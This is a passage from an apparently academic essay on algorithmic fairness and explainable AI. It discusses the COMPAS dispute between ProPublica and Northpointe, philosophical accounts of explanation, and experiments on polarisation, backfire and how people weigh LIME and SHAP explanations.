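COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. In May 2016, the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that it was biased against black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and matched them to criminal records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and treated any score of 5 or more as a flag. For the 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants in their error analysis, they found:

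| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge on the two middle rows. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, based its defence on the bottom row. It argued that its flags were about equally accurate for both races and that the gap in errors was "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups with different scores. *Response to ProPublica*, from Northpointe's successor Equivant, likewise complains that the reporters chose statistics that ignore the groups' different rates of reoffending.

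ProPublica conceded that different arrest rates would lead to more black defendants being flagged as likely to reoffend, but said this was "not the whole story". A judge wants to know how likely a flagged defendant is to reoffend, whereas a defendant who won't reoffend wants to know how likely he is to be flagged anyway. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, told the reporters that the same system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's.

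Chouldechova's formula shows that some such gap was unavoidable, because 51% of one group and 39% of the other had reoffended and the flags were about equally reliable for both. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016) reanalysed the data for the *Washington Post* in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*. They traced the dispute to "a subtle ethical question": what it means for an algorithm to be fair. They also pointed out that it would be hard to call a score fair if a seven meant different things for white and black defendants. Among defendants with a score of seven, 60% of the white and 61% of the black defendants had reoffended.

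Calculation could settle the part of the dispute that was about method. Northpointe objected that ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones. ProPublica replied that counting only high scores made the disparity worse, with black defendants who did not reoffend three times as likely to be flagged as white defendants who did not. Chouldechova also found a large gap at a higher cutoff. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how the reporters had built their dataset, which had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake affected the share of flags that were right, but it hardly changed the error rates ProPublica had based its case on.

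It is harder to establish whether arrests are a good measure of crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures in which police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people recorded as not reoffending may have done so without getting caught. Corbett-Davies and colleagues add that heavier policing of black neighbourhoods may lead to more arrests for the same behaviour. If so, the true reoffending rates could be closer than 51% and 39%, and Northpointe's defence would be weaker. But unless the true rates are equal, better data would still leave a choice between the two standards.

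COMPAS is an imperfect test of what explanation can achieve, since Northpointe kept its formula secret. Publishing the formula might have resolved other complaints, such as those about inputs that stand in for race. It wouldn't have affected this dispute, because anyone can calculate both sides' figures from the scores and the arrests without knowing how COMPAS produced the scores.

### What else a verdict needs

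An explanation can still give people what they need to judge a decision for themselves. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, argues that it is often enough for the explanation to resemble the way people explain their own actions, by beliefs and aims, and to let them predict what the system will do with other inputs. If a town council bans tall buildings, residents want to know the two or three considerations that swayed most members, and scans of the members' brains would not help them. The explanation method LIME revealed that one image classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. People can see that this is a bad reason without inspecting the classifier's inner workings.

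The snow is an easy case, though, because everyone agrees that snow doesn't make an animal a wolf. Zerilli accepts that such explanations don't justify decisions by themselves. The person assessing a decision must already know the standards of the field, such as fair sentencing or prudent lending. In the COMPAS dispute, people disagreed about the standards themselves, so two competent assessors could reach opposite verdicts from the same adequate explanation.

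Zerilli would also be more satisfied with Ruth's letter than Babic and colleagues would. They regard LIME and SHAP as after-the-fact rationalisations, which are supposed to give the motivating reason for a decision but don't. These methods don't give a normative reason either, since they involve no moral reasoning. Zerilli replies to this kind of criticism that people's accounts of their own decisions are simplified too, and that a simplified account is good enough if it reliably predicts behaviour.

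An explanation that predicts a model's outputs may not be enough for judging whether the model is fair. Zerilli discusses an explanation that gives race as the reason for a high risk score, when the model used age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Zerilli calls this explanation misleading in some measure but still valuable, because it reflects the correlation. Yet many people think it is wrong to use race and acceptable to use criminal history. Given this explanation, they would condemn the model for using race when it hadn't, even if the explanation predicted its scores well.

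*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) argues that a model's reliability isn't enough to justify acting on its output when the consequences for someone are serious. Reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. An expert birdwatcher who recognises a flycatcher at a glance is justified in her belief even if she can't say how she recognised it, while a novice who guesses correctly is not. By the same reasoning, people can be justified in believing the output of a well-tested model that nobody understands. But the paper argues that before anyone acts on that output, the person affected must be able to contest the decision, and somebody must be answerable for it. A prisoner can't tell a risk model about extenuating circumstances, so the paper calls for human procedures around the model that can consider them.

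Those procedures would help Ruth, who could tell the bank that both her late payments fell in a month she spent in hospital. They would do less for an innocent defendant in group A. She can't prove that she won't reoffend, and even if she won her appeal, the system would still flag 20% of the innocent people in her group. Smart and colleagues themselves describe the ability to challenge predictions as necessary but insufficient for moral justification.

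In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2019) similarly argues that a user may not trust a model even if it has a long record of accurate predictions and the user has received a clear explanation of its behaviour. Páez reasons that trusting involves deciding to accept an output and act on it, and that this decision depends on the user's interests, goals, resources and tolerance for risk.

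Páez leaves open whether decision theory can capture this, but a simple calculation illustrates the point. Suppose a judge thinks that releasing someone who reoffends is $k$ times as bad as jailing someone who wouldn't have. If $p$ is the chance that the defendant will reoffend, jail does less expected harm when

$$p \times k > 1-p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{1}{1+k}$$

Chouldechova cites estimates of this ratio that range from 2.6 to more than 15. At 2.6, the judge should jail anyone whose risk is above 28%, and at 15, anyone above about 6%. Two judges using these different ratios could agree that a defendant's risk is 15%, and agree entirely on why, but one would release him and the other would jail him.

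The bank's 75% cutoff reflects a similar judgement. It makes sense for a lender that loses three times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. The calculation leaves out the harm a mistaken refusal would do to Ruth, and including it would lower the cutoff. But Páez's argument is about trust, which people can also withhold when a decision is justified. For example, someone with little money to spare might reasonably refuse to depend on a system that treats everyone well.

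Babic and colleagues conclude that people subject to automated decisions, such as loan applicants, need a right to a justification more than a right to an explanation. Requiring decision-makers to state their reasons lets others examine those reasons, which checks the decision-makers' power. Stating reasons also shows respect for the person they turn down.

This seems to explain what Ruth is missing, but a justification may not produce agreement either. In another example from Babic and colleagues, 100 patients are waiting for kidneys. The 50 white patients are in their fifties and in poor health, the 50 black patients are in their twenties and in good health, and every white patient ranks above every black one. The ranking looks indefensible, but they then suppose that coin flips decided it. Someone who cares about neutral procedures might now accept the ranking, while someone who cares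 about outcomes might still reject it. They don't choose between the two approaches in general, though they think a lottery would ordinarily be the wrong way to allocate organs.

Political philosophers who follow John Rawls try to limit such disagreements through *public reason*, the idea that those in power should rely only on reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. This would rule out penalties for red sports cars. It probably wouldn't settle the choice between Northpointe's standard and ProPublica's, since a reasonable person could accept either.

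### Finding the value in dispute

An explanation that doesn't end a disagreement may still be useful if it shows people which value they disagree about. The debate after ProPublica's report partly supports this. At first the two sides seemed to be disputing a fact, whether COMPAS was biased. By the end of 2016, according to ProPublica, four groups of researchers had independently concluded that no formula could satisfy both standards when arrest rates differed. The remaining question was which errors mattered more.

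Once people know that, they can discuss how much of one thing they would give up for another. Chouldechova reinterpreted the COMPAS scores so that they were wrong equally often about black and white defendants. Flags were then right 69% of the time for black defendants and 59% for white ones, so a flag no longer meant the same thing for both groups. People can also look for ways to make the choice matter less. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggested replacing money bail with something like electronic monitoring, so that nobody would go to jail because of a wrong flag.

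However, it took an audit of thousands of scores and arrests to find this disagreement. No explanation of one defendant's score would have revealed it, just as Ruth can't learn from her letter how often the bank turns away people who would have repaid. Someone still has to choose a standard, as Amsterdam later had to when it built a system to screen welfare applications. Broward County officials told ProPublica that neither its findings nor the research that followed had changed how they used the scores.

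## Experiments on opposed beliefs and shared evidence

Probability theory shows that shared evidence can move people's beliefs further apart, but not how often this happens. Psychologists have been testing this since the 1970s, mostly with evidence about the death penalty, gun control or taxes, and rarely with AI decisions. Their findings seem to conflict, partly because three different things can happen when Anna and Ben read the same letter from Ruth's bank.

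They might rate the letter differently, with Anna calling it thorough and Ben calling it evasive. They might update by different amounts, so that Anna's probability that the system is fair rises from 0.70 to 0.82 but Ben's only from 0.30 to 0.33. Or they might move in opposite directions, with Ben's probability falling to 0.20. Researchers call movement against the evidence *backfire* or *backlash*, and it can be rational, as the Bayesian examples showed. Ben could find the letter evasive and still move a little towards the bank's view, so different ratings don't prove that the friends' beliefs have moved apart. The gap between their probabilities grows from 0.40 to 0.49 if Ben moves less than Anna, and to 0.62 if the letter backfires. Both count as polarisation, but only backfire leaves Ben less convinced that the system is fair than if the bank had sent nothing.

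### The death penalty study

The experiment that Jern and colleagues reinterpreted comes from *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979). They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm, consistent views, half of them for the death penalty and half against. Each student read about two studies that the researchers had made up. One found that the death penalty deters murder, and the other found the opposite.

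The students first saw only a study's result and reported how far it had changed their minds, on a scale from −8 to 8. They then read about its methods, its critics and the replies to those critics. After rating how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, they reported again how far their minds had changed. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure online with 118 people and got much the same pattern:

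| Average score | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, repeat | Opponents, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
| How convincing: study finding the opposite | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Reported change in support for the death penalty | +1.5 | −1.7 | +2.6 | −3.1 |

Both sides found the study they liked more convincing, and both reported that the mixed evidence had strengthened their views.

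The 1979 experiment gives some reason to doubt that fuller explanations bring agreement. When students had seen only each study's results, both groups reported shifting their views toward those results. Their reports diverged only after they read the methods and criticisms, perhaps because these gave them grounds for dismissing the study they disliked. But when the experiment was repeated, the groups' reports diverged after they had seen only the results, so the extra detail may not have caused the original divergence.

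The larger problem is that the students reported their own changes of mind. Someone annoyed by a study may say "I'm more against it than ever" to express her annoyance, even if her opinion hasn't changed. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that asked people for their opinion before and after seeing the evidence, and compared the answers, has found polarisation. In four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial bias in how people rated the evidence, but the polarisation they observed was in reported attitude change. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, separated people who moved from a moderate position to an extreme one from people who started out neutral and formed an opinion. They called the first kind of change "real but infrequent". That fits the other results, since a few people can become more extreme without shifting their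 group's average.

The 1979 experiment also had no control group. Every student read the same mixed evidence, so the researchers had nobody to compare them with.

### Reading the same table differently

The difference in ratings has held up much better. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) showed how it arises. People spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, looked harder for flaws in them, and judged them weaker.

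In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested whether people who are better at assessing evidence are less biased. They gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results and asked what it showed. Some got a table about a new skin cream, and others got one about a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The numbers were always the same, but the researchers swapped the column headings so that the table showed the cream or the ban helping in half the versions and doing harm in the rest.

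The numbers were chosen to mislead a hasty reader. In an invented example, 200 people who used the cream got better and 80 got worse, while 100 people who didn't use it got better and 20 got worse. Only 71% of the users improved, compared with 83% of the others, but the cream looks effective because 200 is by far the biggest number.

Overall, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer. With the skin cream, people with higher numeracy (skill and care with numbers) did better, and politics made no real difference. With the gun ban, people were more often right if the correct answer suited their politics, by about 25 percentage points among those with low numeracy and 45 points among those with high numeracy. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people had used their skill selectively, doing the harder calculation when the easy reading gave an answer they disliked.

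The finding about numeracy has mostly failed to replicate. If it were generally true, teaching people to read explanations would deepen their disagreements. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the test with 2,355 people from a panel that represents the US population, after one of the original researchers agreed that the panel was suitable. They kept the original numbers and used five political topics. People were again more accurate when the correct answer suited their politics, by 9.3 percentage points, but numeracy helped them just as much when the answer was unwelcome. On gun control, politics made a difference of 19 points among the less numerate and only 2 among the more numerate. This is the reverse of what Kahan and colleagues found, although the reversal could be due to chance.

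Stagnaro and colleagues list ten earlier replications, of which one succeeded, six failed and three had mixed results. Some of the failed replications still found political bias. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, found political bias among 746 people, but it was no stronger in those with high numeracy. *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, which used two fictitious sets of results, also found that people were biased towards their own attitudes, but its test of whether numeracy affected the direction of that bias was inconclusive.

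The bias isn't universal either. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, 1,114 people read tables on subjects such as masks, lockdowns and vaccines, and Democrats and Republicans interpreted them about equally well.

Together with the death penalty ratings, this is good evidence that people often judge or read evidence in favour of what they already think. It is weaker evidence about whether people change their minds, because Kahan's participants only had to say what the table showed, and a person can read a table correctly without believing it.

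### Which way people move

To see whether evidence moves people in the wrong direction, researchers need to give different evidence to people chosen at random. Guess and Coppock did this in three experiments.

One experiment reused the death penalty materials, but participants read two studies in favour of deterrence, two against, one of each, or pairs that included an inconclusive study. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* corrects the number of participants to 686. Reading two studies in favour of deterrence, rather than two against, raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty.

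In another experiment, 1,169 people watched videos about the minimum wage. Among those who already wanted a higher minimum wage, people who watched two videos against raising it suggested a wage about $1.70 lower than people who watched one video from each side.

The third experiment took place days after a mass shooting in Orlando in 2016, when opinions on gun control were presumably hard to shift. A nationally representative sample of 2,122 people saw evidence for gun control, evidence against it, or none. The evidence for gun control had almost no effect on anyone. The evidence against gun control lowered support for stricter laws by about seven percentage points among people who had favoured them, the group with the most reason to resist that evidence.

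Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimates were in the direction of the evidence, though only 11 were statistically significant. Guess and Coppock concede that an average can hide a minority who moved the other way. In the minimum wage experiment, people's answers also varied more after one pair of opposing videos than after neutral videos, with standard deviations of $4.28 and $2.77. Backfire could cause that, but so could some people moving further than others in the same direction.

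The term "backfire effect" comes from a 2010 experiment by Nyhan and Reifler, in which conservatives who read a correction saying that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had them. Wood and Porter tried to reproduce the effect on a large scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), correcting misleading statements by American politicians. An early version, which Poynter (2016) reported, covered 36 topics and found backfire only on Iraqi weapons. The final version covered 52 topics and more than 10,000 people and found no backfire.

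The corrections clearly worked on 85% of topics for liberals, 96% for moderates and 83% for conservatives, according to Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018). The Logic of Science's *Is the "backfire effect" real?* (2026) lists more than a dozen other studies in which the backfire effect was absent or inconsistent, several of them co-written by the researchers who first reported it.

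Backfire may still happen to some people on some subjects, but it is a poor default assumption. If a bank finds that its letters make customers more hostile, it should probably examine the letters before blaming the customers' prior beliefs.

### How far people move

In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) argues that opposed groups usually move in the same direction by similar amounts in response to information. He acknowledges that the strong version of this claim, that information has exactly the same effect on everyone, is false. He defends the weak version, that backfire doesn't occur, as the norm while allowing for rare exceptions. In 20 earlier experiments, Coppock (2016) found no group, whether defined by demographics or prior attitudes, that moved away from the information.

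But effects described as "similar" can differ considerably in size. In one of Coppock's experiments, people read a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax. Among participants recruited online, the article raised support by 1.13 points on a seven-point scale for Republicans and by 0.54 points for Democrats. Coppock counts this as parallel movement because the article persuaded some people in both parties. Yet Republicans started out more supportive and moved twice as far, so the gap between the parties, already more than a point, grew by 0.59. In a second sample, of policy professionals, the effects were 0.52 for Republicans and 0.29 for Democrats, and that difference could easily be chance.

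So the gap can widen even when nobody reacts against the evidence. It is less clear how often this happens than how rarely backfire occurs, because detecting a difference between two small effects takes a much larger experiment than detecting either effect. Coppock estimates that a typical effect is about five percentage points, and that between a third and a half of it remains after ten days. With an effect that small, one letter would barely narrow a gap like Anna and Ben's, even if both friends responded to it in the same way.

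People also seem to change their view of the facts more readily than their view of what to do about them. In the death penalty experiment, both sides' beliefs about deterrence moved by about a point, but support for the punishment moved by 0.68 points among supporters and only 0.23 among opponents. Someone who thinks executions are wrong in themselves has little reason to change her mind if she learns that they deter murder. *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result from eight experiments during the 2020 US election, in which fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate but had "minuscule" effects on their attitudes.

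The philosopher Dan Williams argues in *Right and Left Are Seeing Two Different Worlds*, an essay for the magazine Persuasion, that people who accept the same facts may still disagree about which ones matter and what they are examples of. Anna might see the bank's refusal to lend to Ruth as prudent, while Ben might see it as one more case of banks turning away people who need money.

Coppock makes an exception for *group cues*, which are messages about who supports a position. When people learn that Republicans in Congress support a bill, Republicans usually become more supportive of it and Democrats less. He treats these cues separately from facts and arguments, though he admits that the two are often mixed. The death penalty studies came from fictitious researchers with no obvious side. But Ruth's letter comes from the bank that turned her down, so Ben also learns from it whose account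 he is reading.

### Arguments from a chatbot

Talking with an AI system can shift even beliefs that people might be expected to defend stubbornly. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had a chatbot discuss conspiracy theories with people who believed them. According to *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), the chatbot helped people reject these theories by giving each person tailored counterarguments in an in-depth conversation.

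This result counts against the idea that strong prior beliefs make explanation futile. It is less informative about shared evidence, because each person got different arguments. A chatbot could at least address what Ben knows about short leases, which a standard letter can't do. But a chatbot arguing against a conspiracy theory isn't defending its owner's decision, and the person talking to it isn't waiting for a loan.

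Wu and colleagues ran an experiment with 304 people in the United States. Participants used a slider to show how strongly they believed a factual claim or agreed with an opinion, read an AI system's response, and then set the slider again. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed their beliefs most. Highly confident responses also shifted beliefs but persuaded fewer people to change sides.

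Participants moved against the AI system's position surprisingly often. When the researchers asked which side they thought the system was on, many of these participants answered incorrectly, so what looks like backfire may partly be misunderstanding.

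## Experiments on prior beliefs and AI explanations

Prior beliefs might matter less when people interpret an AI system's output, because few people hold views about a statistical model as firmly as they do about gun control. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) measured this most directly, in one experiment with laypeople and another with property experts. Both groups were users, like Ruth's loan officer.

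### Lending to strangers

In the first experiment, 607 people from an online panel played an investment game for money. In each round, a participant had 10 units and read ten facts about a borrower, such as how competitive, patient or agreeable the borrower was. She could keep the units or lend them, which left her with 20 if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise. The borrowers were real people who had made their choices in an earlier study.

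Participants first made decisions about ten borrowers without AI help. For the next twenty, everyone saw an AI system's prediction of whether the borrower would repay, and one group also saw a LIME explanation, with coloured bars showing how much each trait had raised or lowered the prediction. Participants then decided on the first ten borrowers again, without AI help and with no hint that they had seen these borrowers before. They did not learn during the game which decisions had been right.

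People who had seen only predictions ended up weighing the traits much as they had at the start. Explanations changed people's weighting, but not equally for every trait. Participants already tended to avoid competitive borrowers and favour patient ones, and the bars in the explanations supported both tendencies. The explanations raised the weight participants gave to competitiveness by 149% and to patience by 59%, even after the bars were removed. Participants had relied on agreeableness more than on any other trait, although the AI's predictions hardly depended on it. They gave it 45% less weight while they could see the bars, but returned to their earlier weighting once the bars were gone.

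What people learned about competitiveness from the explanations made them worse at the game. The most competitive borrowers repaid 77% of the time and the rest 80%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet in the final stage, people who had seen explanations lent to only 45% of the most competitive borrowers, compared with 55% among people who had seen predictions alone. Across all borrowers in that stage, people who had seen explanations made the right decision 56.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% for those who had seen only predictions.

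That loss is partly due to how the game was set up. Nearly four in five borrowers repaid, so anyone who lent every time would have beaten the AI, which was right 69% of the time. Any explanation that gave people a new reason not to lend was likely to cost them money. The contrast between competitiveness and agreeableness is more interesting, but it rests on very few traits, and learning that a trait hardly matters only mildly contradicts people's prior beliefs. The second experiment tested stronger contradictions.

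### Pricing flats

For that experiment, Bauer and colleagues recruited 153 people who had worked in the German property industry for an average of 14 years. The experts estimated the asking price per square metre of flats that differed in only three ways: whether the flat was in Frankfurt or Cologne, whether it had a balcony, and how many people in the district voted Green. They first set sliders to show how many euros they thought each feature added or took away, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

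They then priced eight more flats. Some had no aid, some saw an AI system's predicted price, and some saw that price with SHAP values, which gave each feature's contribution in euros. Afterwards everyone set the sliders again without help.

Experts who had no aid changed their slider settings by an average of €166, presumably because people don't repeat their own guesses exactly. Those who saw predictions changed theirs by €165, so predictions alone had no measurable effect. Those who also saw explanations changed theirs by €299.

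To find out how much of that change was movement towards the explanations, Bauer and colleagues started from the idea that a new belief is a weighted average:

$$\text{new belief} = a \times \text{old belief} + (1-a) \times \text{explanation}$$

If $a$ is 1, the expert has ignored the explanation, and if it is 0, she has adopted it completely. A regression on all the experts' answers then estimated the two weights that best fitted their final beliefs, separately and without forcing them to add up to 1. The weight on the explanation is its *pull*. A pull of 0.3 means that for each extra €100 in the displayed effect, the final belief tended to be €30 higher, given the same old belief.

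Bauer and colleagues allowed an explanation's pull to differ depending on whether it agreed or conflicted with the expert's old belief. They counted an explanation as agreeing if it had the same sign as the belief, regardless of size. For example, if an expert thought a high Green vote added €100 and the model's figure was +€600, the two counted as agreeing. About half the explanations agreed by this definition.

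| | Pull when conflicting | Pull when agreeing | For a displayed effect of €600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All beliefs | 0.303 | 0.469 | €182 or €281 |
| Less confident beliefs | 0.344 | 0.451 | €206 or €271 |
| Confident beliefs (4 or 5 out of 5) | 0.145 | 0.446 | €87 or €268 |

Explanations that conflicted with an expert's prior belief had about a third less influence overall than explanations that agreed with it, and two thirds less when the expert was confident. Prior belief had this large effect even though the experts were professionals judging balconies, with no obvious political or personal reason to resist.

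But the pull of conflicting explanations was still positive. On average, even confident experts moved towards a figure that contradicted them, so this experiment doesn't support the idea that unwelcome explanations backfire. The estimate is imprecise. With a standard error of 0.067, the true pull could be anywhere between about 0.01 and 0.28, and a few experts could have moved the other way even though the average was positive.

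Confident experts took about as much from agreeing explanations as unsure experts did (middle column of the table), but less from conflicting ones. This difference between confident and unsure experts is uncertain. The data include only 222 confident beliefs, from at most 59 experts, and a rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that chance could account for it. The evidence for a difference between agreeing and conflicting explanations is stronger.

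Unequal pulls don't necessarily drive people apart, because the person who disagrees with an explanation also has further to travel. Suppose two confident experts hold opposite views about the Green vote, both see a figure of +€600, and each forms a weighted average using the pulls from the table:

| | Expert who agrees | Expert who disagrees | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild views, before | +€200 | −€200 | €400 |
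| Mild views, after | +€378 | −€84 | €462 |
| Strong views, before | +€400 | −€400 | €800 |
| Strong views, after | +€489 | −€255 | €744 |

The experts with mild views end up further apart, though both move toward the explanation. The same thing happened to Republicans and Democrats who read Rand Paul's article on the flat tax. The experts with strong views end up a little closer together.

Bauer and colleagues warn that explanations could make decisions depend more on which employee handles a case. For example, a loan officer who already distrusts people who move house would give weight to the line about Ruth's eight months at her address, while a colleague without that distrust would mostly ignore it. They present this as an implication, not a measured result, and the arithmetic suggests that explanations could either increase or reduce this dependence.

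### Bias, or doubt about the explanation

According to Bauer and colleagues, it is a sign of confirmation bias that explanations influence people more when they agree with what those people already believe, because someone who followed Bayes' rule would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it agreed with her. But that is true only if she knows exactly how accurate the explanations are. If she has doubts about them, a surprising explanation also counts as evidence against its source, as the bank's assurance did for Ben.

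An invented example shows how much difference this can make. An expert thinks there is an even chance that the SHAP values are exactly right. Otherwise they are worthless, and any figure between −€2,500 and +€2,500 is equally likely to appear. Her own belief about the Green vote is a bell curve centred on either +€300 or −€300, and she now sees a figure of +€600. The probability that she should give to the figure being right, which is also the weight she should put on it, is

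$$\text{weight} = \frac{f(600)}{f(600) + \tfrac{1}{5000}}$$

where $f(600)$ is the height of her bell curve at €600. A confident expert has a narrow curve (here, a standard deviation of €400) and an unsure one has a wide curve (€800).

| | Weight when conflicting (expected −€300) | Weight when agreeing (expected +€300) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure expert | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Confident expert | 0.28 | 0.79 |

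The weights are higher than the pulls that Bauer and colleagues found, because the numbers are made up, but the pattern is similar. Whether the explanation agrees with the expert's prior belief makes a modest difference to the unsure expert and a large one to the confident expert. Both still move towards the explanation when it contradicts them, and the confident expert who expected −€300 ends at −€44. Neither expert is biased, since each is judging whether the figure is more likely to come from a good method or a broken one.

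The experts had reason to doubt the model. They got no feedback on its accuracy, and they had spent years in a trade that it had learned from about 5,000 advertisements. The asymmetry in their answers therefore can't establish confirmation bias by itself. An experiment could test for it by showing some experts a long, verified record of the model's accuracy. The asymmetry should shrink in that group if it comes from doubt about the model, and mostly remain if the experts are protecting their beliefs.

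The laypeople's decisions are harder to excuse. When the AI predicted that a highly competitive borrower would repay, participants who saw the explanation refused to lend 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for those who saw only the prediction. The explanation showed a long negative bar for competitiveness, but the prediction already took that into account. Anyone who trusted the method enough to believe the bar should also have followed the prediction, but these participants accepted the one part of the calculation that suited them and rejected the result. They had no less confidence in the AI than the other group, since both groups expected it to be right about 71% of the time.

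### Mistaking the model for the world

People sometimes learn too much from an explanation. In their last task, the property experts priced a single flat in Chemnitz without help. Chemnitz is a mid-sized city in eastern Germany whose housing market is very different from those of Frankfurt and Cologne, and the model had no data from it.

| Average estimate for Chemnitz (€ per square metre) | Few Green voters | Many Green voters |
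|---|---|---|
| Had no aid earlier | 4,752 | 5,231 |
| Had seen predictions | 5,141 | 4,600 |
| Had seen predictions with explanations | 3,140 | 6,092 |

The last group had seen SHAP values showing that in the two western cities a high Green vote added about €650 to the model's price and a low one took off about €610. They applied the same pattern in Chemnitz but exaggerated it, and their averages for districts with many and few Green voters differed by nearly €3,000. The samples are small, and the effect for districts with many Green voters is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Still, the difference came from the experts who had changed their minds most about Green voters, as one would expect if the explanations had caused it.

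*Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions about the world?* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) describes a related error. Across two experiments with 364 people, reading counterfactual explanations made participants more likely to think that the factors mentioned cause the outcome in real life. Most AI systems pick up correlations, which don't justify that conclusion. The statement that the bank would have lent to Ruth if she had owed less describes the bank's model, and it would be true even if debts had no effect on whether people repay. In the second experiment, telling participants that AI systems capture correlations, and not necessarily causes, reduced the error.

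People also read too much into clear explanations. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues gave 200 people explanations of models so simple that the explanations could not misrepresent them. For each explanation, participants judged one statement about something it contained and one about something it left out. They understood feature importance scores and pictures of the model's decision boundary best, but were also most likely to draw unsupported conclusions from them. People who over-read an explanation were more confident than those who saw its limits.

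A counterfactual, for example, doesn't rank the inputs by importance, but Ruth could easily take hers to mean that debt mattered most. Readers presumably fill such gaps with what they already believe. If so, Anna and Ben could both pass a test on the contents of Ruth's letter and still interpret it differently.

Training in AI doesn't seem to prevent unwarranted trust. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared people with and without an AI background and found that both groups put too much faith in numbers, though for different reasons. Both groups also found uses for explanations that the designers had not intended.

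### Views of fairness and first impressions

Ruth's friends were arguing about whether a system is fair, not about matters of fact such as prices and repayments. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) came closest to that question in *Explaining Models*. They asked more than 160 online workers to judge the fairness of a model that predicted reoffending from the COMPAS data, and varied the style of explanation. Some explanations described the whole model, and others dealt with the individual defendant, for instance by comparing him with similar people.

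Participants' prior beliefs about algorithmic fairness affected how they reacted to the different styles of explanation. Some styles also inherently made the model seem less fair, and some were better at exposing a particular kind of unfairness. The result supports the idea that no single explanation works equally well for everyone. It is weaker evidence of polarisation, because two people can prefer opposite styles without their views moving further apart.

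A prior belief can also come from a user's first few tasks with a system. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI Systems*, had people use a system that recognised activities in cooking videos to check whether cooks were following kitchen rules. Some participants started with tasks the system did well, and others with tasks it did badly. Those with a good first impression relied on the system too much and made more errors. Those with a bad one made fewer errors because they relied more on themselves, but they underestimated what the system could do. The order in which people see the same outputs can therefore change their opinion of a system. A loan officer whose first week with the bank's model went badly might be suspicious of its explanations long afterwards.

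### Experiments with little sign of an effect

Two newer studies looked at subjects on which prior beliefs should matter a good deal, politics and COVID-19, and found little.

In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) asked 124 Americans in August 2024 whether short news extracts leaned left, right or neither way. Participants answered once, saw the answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o and an explanation, and then answered again. Some got a one-sentence explanation and others got three detailed points. Participants' political leaning did not significantly predict their first answers, or how often their final answers matched the publisher's usual rating.

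The length of the explanation mattered more. People changed 20% of their answers after a detailed explanation and 8% after a brief one. Among those who initially disagreed with the AI, 32 out of 76 switched to its answer after a detailed explanation, compared with 10 out of 68 after a brief one. The two versions sometimes gave different answers about the same article, but the gap between detailed and brief explanations remained when the researchers excluded those articles.

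Agreement among participants also rose by the end, from 0.18 to 0.28 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This slightly supports the idea that explanations help people agree, but the AI's answer matched the publisher's rating only about half the time, and people became more confident whether it matched or not. Because everyone saw the answer and explanation together, the study can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the answer.

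The study also does not show that politics is irrelevant to how people read explanations. The most informative test is whether Republicans are more readily persuaded by explanations that Republicans would like, and Democrats by ones that Democrats would like. The study had little chance of detecting this because it included only 21 Republicans, who made 63 judgements between them.

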